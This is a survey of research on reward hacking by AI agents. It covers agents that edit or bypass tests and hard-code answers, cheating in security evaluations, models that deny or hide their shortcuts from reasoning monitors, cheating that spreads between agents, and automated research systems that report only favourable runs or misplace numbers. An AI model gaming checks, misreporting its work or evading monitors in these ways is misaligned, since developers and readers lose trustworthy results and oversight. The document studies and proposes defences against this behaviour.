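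Removing or bypassing failing tests suppresses unwelcome data. Other shortcuts leave the tests alone and fabricate welcome data. For example, a program may recognise a test's inputs and return the expected answers without computing anything. MIRI's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents do both, and that they sometimes ignore instructions against it even as they mention those instructions in their reasoning.

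A missing test doesn't prove tampering, because people also delete tests, usually for good reasons. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of six Java programs in which, when a change made tests fail, developers deleted them more often than they repaired them. They usually deleted a test because the code it exercised no longer existed. To measure tampering, researchers need tasks where they can distinguish it from legitimate deletion.

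### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built coding tasks in which no program can both follow the written task and pass the tests. They took two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (real bugs in larger open-source projects), and used a language model to alter the tests so that they conflicted with the written task. In the one-off version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range, and the altered test requires 3 where the correct count is 2. In the conflicting version, the tests require two different results for the same input.

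The prompt told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent that passes has therefore broken its instructions, so the pass rate measures cheating directly. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the project's real fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. They discarded the tasks where either passed, which left 349. The 103 LiveCodeBench problems had no standard solutions, so the researchers did not run this check on them.

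GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. Pass rates on the LiveCodeBench problems were lower, and GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of the one-off ones.

Stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, even though all the altered versions were equally impossible to complete honestly. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need longer to understand a difficult project, even just to find a shortcut.

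Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79 percent of their successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. Besides editing tests, they wrote code that treated the test inputs as special cases, made comparisons return true regardless of the values, or tracked earlier calls so that repeating a call gave a different result.

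When the researchers made the tests read-only, agents could no longer get credit for editing them, and the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell sharply. Agents could still cheat with methods that change the program instead of the tests. Hiding the tests altogether brought cheating close to zero, since an agent cannot tailor its code to a test it has never seen. But agents also use tests to check their own work, and hiding them lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access did not lower those scores.

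Instructions made a large difference on the smaller problems and a modest one on the larger projects. The researchers also tried letting agents flag errors in the task for a human, which ended the run at once.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt replaced by the strictest | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Looser prompt replaced by the strictest | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
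| Looser prompt replaced by a strict one | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Looser prompt replaced by a strict one | SWE-bench, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task and stop | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task and stop | SWE-bench, conflicting | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Where it worked, it may have done so partly because it replaced a loop in which the agent repeatedly submitted code and got a test failure in response. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent and honest success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

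Language models can also monitor an agent's work for cheating. The monitors in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks, where a change can spread over many files and the agent may offer a plausible reason for it. *EvilGenie* found that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests improved detection very little. An agent may also fail a held-out test because of an honest mistake.

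### Rates in late 2026

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now old. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026, and one of its benchmarks measures reward hacking in general, not just test tampering. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gives these rates, from 25 test scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
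| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One hack in 25 scenarios would be 4 percent, so the lowest figure presumably averages over repeated runs. Gray Swan's announcement gives a slightly different range, 0.7 to 9.5 percent, for the five models with the lowest rates, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between developers is too wide to come from small differences in counting. It suggests that reward hacking is not an inevitable result of training capable models, although the figures do not show what the developers with lower rates did differently.

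Gray Swan sells AI security and runs private evaluations for AI labs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Others can examine its results. The case for taking the scores seriously, as Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes settings, but the scenarios themselves cannot establish this.

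*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a different kind of task, in which models had to hack into a simulated computer network, within set rules, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules, but did not use the word to imply an intent to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

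The five models tested, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, all tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 percent. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitoring model may have missed some cases. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, it found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and it thinks the details of training matter more. In one evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

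Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but called it permitted, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models that had exploited its scoring code disavowed such strategies when asked. The two findings are compatible, since a model can reject cheating as a strategy and still not call what it just did cheating.

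Reading the models' reasoning helped only partly. Models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, but in AISI's tests they often did not discuss the cheating there. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote anything about the specific action that broke the rules. Sometimes a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action. MIRI cites a more encouraging figure from the researcher Kunvar Thaman, who found an explicit rationale in the reasoning for 72 percent of reward hacking episodes. Even at that rate, a monitor that relied on the stated rationale would have none to check in the other 28 percent.

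### Why agents rarely remove tests in ordinary work

Studies of everyday programming report much less alarming behavior. Milanese and colleagues examined 114,134 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, in 391 Java projects. They compared the 18,375 that showed traces of a coding agent with the rest. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high when an agent had taken part. Pull requests with agent involvement also modified existing tests less often and added new tests more often. When they did modify tests, they more often added assertions.

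*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,259 changes in which agents tried to make software faster. Agents changed tests in 472 of them but removed test cases in only three. The count of whole files removed is higher, at 123 of the 2,223 touched, but two changes accounted for 76 of the removals.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four coding agents add features to 20 small programs over 504 steps. The tasks asked for new tests, so agents edited test files in most steps. A search for signs of tampering flagged 45 steps, in which agents had removed 101 assertion lines. But no agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version passed its tests while failing the original ones. The agents may have removed the assertions because the requested features changed what the program should do.

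These results can be reconciled with a cheating rate of 76 percent. An agent can pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench* only by cheating. Dhuri's agents, working without a rules file, passed an average of 98.2 percent of the hidden tests at the final step, so they had almost nothing to gain by tampering. An agent that cheats often on the benchmark could therefore cheat rarely in daily use. For example, if 2 percent of ordinary tasks had a faulty test and the agent cheated on half of those, it would cheat on 1 percent of its tasks overall.

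The studies also count different things. An agent that hard-codes an expected answer removes no test, so a count of deletions would miss it. Milanese and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests, so any reviewers may have already rejected the worst changes. Their study concludes that the relationship between agents and test quality remains uncertain. Qi, Li and colleagues included rejected changes, so review is less likely to explain their low count. But when they reran 30 merged changes, 14 altered how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered.

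Dhuri's study contains a good example of a failure that only looks like test tampering. One agent, Codex CLI, read a page of general rules that included a requirement the task did not ask for, then implemented that requirement and wrote tests for it. In 11 of its 36 steps with those rules, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The agent had misjudged which instruction took priority. Its own tests did pass, so that part of the report was true, and it had suppressed nothing. Someone who saw only those test results would have been as falsely reassured as if the agent had tampered with the tests.

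### What else a model learns from cheating

Training that rewards a model for getting past its tests may cause harm beyond bad code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) cites several studies, including one published in 2025 by Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid, as evidence that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a forum post, reports that models fine-tuned on examples of minor cheating then cheated more on tasks where doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. It notes that the models' awareness of being tested may have contributed to this result.

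*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) measured misalignment, meaning conduct at odds with what the developers want, during training. Misalignment rose clearly when a model began to reward hack, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. The timing fits the idea that hacking caused the rise, and the runs without hacking make it less likely that training alone was responsible.

The obvious remedy is to repair the tests so that cheating is not rewarded. When developers cannot find every loophole, they can try inoculation prompting, in which the prompt during training presents the shortcut as acceptable. The model still learns the shortcut. In *Shallow Beliefs*, however, models trained this way scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. One plausible explanation is that a model learns something general about breaking rules only when the shortcut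 it is rewarded for is forbidden.

That explanation appears incomplete, because teaching a model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the wider misalignment. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents that said so. It then expressed the belief far more consistently, even in debate and under adversarial prompting, and spoke more favourably of its own hacks. To prevent the misalignment, permission had to be in the prompt while the model was learning the shortcut.

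Inoculation only keeps the habit of bypassing tests from spreading to other behavior. The model still bypasses tests, which remains a problem for a developer who needs working code.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can also spread without training, when agents see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments, planned in advance, with 20,111 agents, each a separate run of a language model. As in *ImpossibleBench*, each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail, and Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

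Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record but not the sentence.

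Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated. One example was usually enough.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, so seeing a cheat does not lead every model to copy it. Vaid tested no other Anthropic models, but cites a separate study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

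Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. An accepted cheat seems to show agents both that the cheat is allowed and how to write one. A rejection removes the sign of approval, but agents can still read the code. In one experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

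The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. With an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the previous problem cheated on the new one, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the old agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

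Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents each, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. One agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, so the spread did not last.

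Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more than rejections did. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent of agents still cheated. This matters for teams of agents whose tests accept work automatically, because a cheat may be accepted before anyone notices the faulty test.

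The experiments used programming problems with one faulty test each, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it starts in real teams.

### Penalising the reasoning or rewarding the report

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a shortcut, but penalising such reasoning can lead the model to hide the shortcut and still take it. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning. After the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong optimisation kept hacking but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

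Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut doesn't change the reward for taking it. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes 30 percent of the time, a shortcut always passes, and a pass earns 1. The table compares this penalty, set at 0.5, with a separate reward of 0.5 for accurately reporting what the model did.

| What the model does | Reward for passing only | With a penalty for mentioning a shortcut | With a separate reward for an accurate report |
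|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and says so | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Takes a shortcut and does not mention it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When developers penalize a model for mentioning a shortcut, the attempts that score highest are those that take the shortcut without mentioning it. Training makes these attempts more common, even if the model never plans to hide anything. The penalty turns the mention of a shortcut into unwelcome data, and the model learns to suppress it just as it might learn to suppress a failing test.

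Penalizing only a model's final actions, and not its written reasoning, may not prevent concealment. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which concealment arose under such a penalty. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for that model, thezvi says that the model's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring of it when it has an incentive to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks.

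The alternative in the last column adds a separate reward for honest reporting. After the task, the model answers a question about what it did, and the evaluator scores that answer only for accuracy. A shortcut the model admits to then scores higher than one it hides, but it still scores higher than honest work too. The reward therefore gives developers better evidence of shortcuts without discouraging the model from taking them. Developers can use the reports to find and repair faulty tests.

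This works only if the developers keep the two rewards separate. If they withdrew the reward for passing whenever a model admitted a shortcut, the model would score 0.5 for admitting it and 1 for staying silent. They could correct this by raising the reward for an accurate report to 1.2. Honest work would then score 1.5, an admitted shortcut 1.2 and a silent one 1, which is the order the developers want. But the evaluator would have to recognise inaccurate reports, or the model might score 2.2 by taking a shortcut and denying it. Tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench* are useful here, because a pass shows that the model took a shortcut, whatever it reports.

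In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe a method with a similar aim that uses fine-tuning instead of a separate reward. Their tasks contained a hint about which wrong answer would earn a reward, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is A. They first taught a model to acknowledge when such hints influenced its reasoning. All the models learned to exploit the hints, but those with this training almost always admitted it, while standard models usually hid it. The hints were simple and the researchers had planted them, so an admission was easy to check.

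AISI found that models often regard their cheating as permitted, which is a problem for both methods. A model that believes it was allowed to change a test can sincerely answer "no" when asked whether it cheated, so rewarding sincerity would not correct the answer. It is safer for the evaluator to ask which test files the agent changed and compare the answer with a record of edits that the agent cannot alter.

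## Automated research systems that report only the favourable runs

An automated research system can hide failures by running an experiment several times and writing up only the best run. The number in the paper is real, but readers never learn about the runs that would have made it less impressive. Unlike a coding agent, which has to change or get round a test to hide a failure, the research system doesn't need to alter any files.

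### What selection does to a result

An automated research system, often called an AI scientist, is a program that uses language models to carry out the stages of a study. A person usually supplies a topic or a dataset. The system proposes ideas, writes and runs code to test them, selects among the results and writes a paper about the ones it kept. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate some or all of this work. Nine were described as feeding their results back into the next step, but in seven of them an internal score or something similar determined that step. Only one, which predates language-model agents, relied on physical measurements as an outside check.

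Selecting the best result can produce an apparent improvement where none exists. Suppose a system tries five methods on a test set of 1,000 items, and each method has a true accuracy of 50 percent. Chance gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning method looks about 1.8 points better than it is. With 20 methods, the figure is about 3 points. On a new test set, the winner should score about 50 percent. If the methods make many of the same mistakes, their scores rise and fall together and the effect is smaller.

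Reporting only the favourable runs also makes significance tests misleading. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If a system runs twelve independent experiments on effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Anyone who knows about all twelve can apply a stricter threshold of 0.05 / 12, about 0.004, which brings the chance back to just under 5 percent. A reader who sees only the significant result has no reason to make this correction.

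### Selection built into the pipeline

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this problem in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the language models' training data. Each item is a row of symbols with different shapes and colours, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in the fourth position. The research system must develop a classifier that predicts the labels.

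Both systems use a language model to judge finished experiments and select the most promising. The model has access to each classifier's training, validation and test scores. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between methods and keep the test data for a single check afterwards. If the test scores influence the choice, the winner's test score is inflated in the same way as the best of five.

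To measure this influence, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects with five candidate experiments each. The candidates ranked in the same order on all the scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and vice versa, but left the training and validation scores unchanged. The table shows how often each system's selector chose each candidate in 200 trials per condition.

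| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

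A selector that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way both times. The effect was larger in The AI Scientist v2, perhaps because its selector compares all five candidates at once, while Agent Laboratory's scores each one separately.

The reversed sets are artificial, and a careful person might also hesitate to choose a classifier that does well on validation data but badly on test data. But once the test score has influenced the choice, for whatever reason, it is no longer a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on new data.

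The designers built this bias into the pipeline by showing the selector the test scores. They could remove it by withholding those scores until the selector had made its choice, with no change to the language model.

### No peeking and no flattering metrics

Luo and colleagues also tested for a cruder form of misconduct, training on test data, and found that neither system did it. They flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels at random, so that a classifier that had not seen the test labels could reach only about 80 or 70 percent accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported accuracies between 97 and 100 percent in four of its 20 runs, in which it had used a subsample of the data or a synthetic dataset of its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and, according to its logs, created one synthetic dataset to speed up training. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned the change,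 and The AI Scientist v2 also left such changes out of some papers. These omissions would mislead a reader even if the system had only been trying to save time.

For the test of metrics, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then added errors to the test labels so that one measure fell more than the other. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including ten in which it was the lower of the two. The order of the list seems to have mattered more than the scores. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both measures or replaced them with others, again with no sign that it was choosing the more favourable result.

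The test of benchmark selection was less reassuring. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets before running any experiments. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across difficulty groups when it saw only the datasets' names, but when the prompt also gave the best existing score for each dataset, the share of its picks from the easiest group rose from 18 to 47 percent.

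Both systems ran on language models that newer ones have since replaced, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. Anyone can still apply the reversed-score test to a newer system if they can run its selector separately.

### Selection by the model itself

Many researchers now give a coding agent data and a question and let it decide what to report. Any selection of results happens in the agent's own work, so there is no separate selector for a designer to fix.

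In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported significant results 54 to 98 percent of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 percent and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88 percent. An agent that chose one analysis beforehand would do so about 5 percent of the time. By the formula used for the twelve experiments, reporting the best of about 15 independent tests would produce a rate of 54 percent, and reporting the best of about 76 would produce 98 percent.

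The request for something compelling encouraged agents to search, but they responded differently. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On data about immigration, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant.

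InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen, found that agents selected among runs of the same experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

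An agent can also report selectively without being asked for a particular result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with pro-immigration personas tended to report positive effects, and those with anti-immigration personas negative ones. The gap between them was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes.

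The pro- and anti-immigration agents got almost identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. One important decision was whether to measure immigration by how many immigrants lived in a country or how many arrived. Models based on residents usually gave negative effects, while models based on arrivals more often gave positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using arrivals. When two agents with opposing personas got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple model, one treated it as evidence and the other as a sign that the model needed more adjustment. The gap widened again when the agents chose which model to report.

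Most of these analyses looked sound individually. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160, and in a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers passed 31. The human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly, so a pass is modest evidence of quality. The AI reviewer passed analyses from both personas at similar rates. The agents were not scored on agreeing with their personas, so the result is biased selection rather than specification gaming, though readers of the final report lose the same information.

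### When the highest score comes from a shortcut

In *BAITBENCH*, agents try to raise a model's score on a public test set, and the researchers later check the submission on hidden data. In one of the three tasks, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up a user's typical value instead of learning to predict it. In another, the training data contain near-copies of the public test rows. Both shortcuts fail on the hidden data, which contain new users and no copies. In the third task, the labels are random, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to learn.

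The judges found reward hacking in 82.5 percent of verdicts on the task with repeated users, 72.5 percent on the one with near-copies and 16.3 percent on the coin flips. The coin-flip task is most like the case of the five equally good methods. Its smallest version has only 20 test rows, so the best of five random guessers would score about 13 points above chance. Agents often used the test labels to compare models while exploring this task, but the judges did not count that as hacking if the submitted model contained no leaked labels and scored near chance on the hidden data.

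Looking up a user's typical value is a reasonable method if the same users will appear in future data, and half the prompts did not mention validity. The results from prompts that warned against such leaks are therefore better evidence of gaming. The rate was 54.0 percent with the warning and 60.2 percent without it. Many agents also recognised the problem. In about a third of the runs in which it used a shortcut, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut but submitted the result anyway.

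Picking the best of several runs makes such shortcuts more likely to reach the final report. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examined 312 runs by coding agents. Five runs added the labelled evaluation file to their training data, and five others broke a different rule. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. Someone who drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the best would have about a 21 percent chance of keeping one of those seven, although only 3 percent of all runs broke a rule. A researcher could do this in good faith and still publish the work of an agent that cheated.

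### Real numbers in the wrong place

Fabrication means reporting a result that no experiment produced, while selection means reporting a genuine result with misleading omissions. Published evaluations often record only that a paper failed an integrity check, not why. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents wrote follow-up papers on open problems in the computational and physical sciences, and a language model judged each paper's integrity before its scientific merit. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity check.

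Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the judge's verdicts. Papers failed the check that they match their code 52 percent of the time, but failed the check for selective reporting only 5 percent of the time and the check for hard-coded values 1 percent. The 5 percent figure may be too low, because selective reporting is hard to detect even with full records.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. Of 53 reported results without proper support, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, they estimated this share at 81 percent. One paper reported the baseline's score as the new method's. Another presented a single run's result as the average of three, and a third reported an overhead factor of 1.57 when the only matching number in the files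 was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

The other six numbers had no source in the files. Even these may not be fabricated, since an agent could have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature. A misattributed number can make a result look better or worse, so it is not necessarily a sign of selective reporting. Many of these errors look like poor bookkeeping, which calls for better records rather than a different incentive.

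### Agents that gave up their marketable claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found the opposite of cherry-picking. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data it cannot handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

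Before seeing any results, 7 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to cherry-pick or p-hack (search for an analysis that gives a statistically significant result). Four expected the agents to misreport an experiment or lie about its success. The researchers then read the raw logs and all the code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

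The personas agent had planned to claim that certain traits carry over to behaviour it had not trained the model on, but it dropped the claim after an early test found no effect. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the paper's new main claim. The other agent was writing up a negative result when a replication briefly seemed to reverse it. A positive finding would have been easier to promote, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents, which the main agents used for parts of the work, invented or misrepresented results five times. Each time, the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught the problem.

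Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. That agent wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

The papers were honest but poor, and both graders rejected them. The agents had dismissed their best ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. A negative result means little if the test would detect a real effect only one time in five. One agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and did not change course in the remaining 110. Some of the collaborators thought settling on a negative result so early was close to reward hacking, because it gave the agent something to write up without solving the problem. The task did not let the agent decline to write a paper.

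There were also some signs of the selective reporting that the collaborators had expected. One grader thought the results clearly came from choices made after the fact. Both agents sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

The study shows that agents can avoid cherry-picking over several days of work with little supervision, but five runs, two of them pilots, are too few to show that cherry-picking is rare. The agents also had little to gain from an inflated claim, because their instructions pointed them to critical reviewers. In contrast, Gunsilius and colleagues asked their agents for a compelling finding, and the agents in BaitBench were asked for a high score. These different instructions may partly explain why the agents behaved differently. Miao and colleagues cite two studies in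 which explicit prompting led agents to inflate their estimates, while hinting at a preferred direction shifted the results only modestly. BaitBench's warning against leaks also had only a small effect.

### Preregistration

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes its hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, so readers can tell planned tests from chance findings. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for this practice in studies where AI agents are the subjects. Much of the argument also applies when the agents are the researchers.

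Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates. Some versions showed a strong effect like the one seen in people, some showed none and some showed the reverse. Someone could report three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check. Publishing the code would let others reproduce those three results but would not reveal the versions left out.

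Vaccaro rejects the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds to repeat, arguing that low costs make it more necessary because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a result. A researcher could still explore first and register only the version that worked. Vaccaro therefore includes a question in the preregistration template about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, but the researcher can lie. The operator of an automated system could ensure that the plan comes first by having the software withhold the data until the agent files it.

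A preregistered plan has to be detailed to work. Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate, but the gap between opposing personas stayed about the same. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that a complete plan would prevent selection by the agent, but note that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. Preregistration suits a final test of a claim better than the exploration that leads to it.

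### Full logs and code

Luo and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from seeing a system's records. They asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw, including selection after the fact, in sets of projects where half had the flaw. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 74 percent. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws themselves, and these may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones.

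The auditor with full records caught 67 percent of the projects with selection after the fact and wrongly flagged 27 percent of the sound ones. At those rates, if a journal received 1,000 papers and 100 had this flaw, the auditor would flag 67 of those and 243 sound papers, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct. The flags are accurate enough for choosing which papers a person should examine, but not for rejecting papers.

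An automatic check of individual numbers can be more precise. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that certifies a number only if the agent's files contain it in a matching context. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But the program certifies only about a third of the numbers that people can trace, so a missing certificate is not evidence that a result is false. It also cannot detect selective reporting, because a number from the best of five runs still appears in the agent's files.

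Many systems do not yet provide the necessary records. Ding and colleagues found that 83 percent of the 24 systems they examined release code, but only 38 percent release execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. They judged that 67 percent disclose how results were selected, though a second reader agreed with the first on only 60 percent of the systems checked for this.

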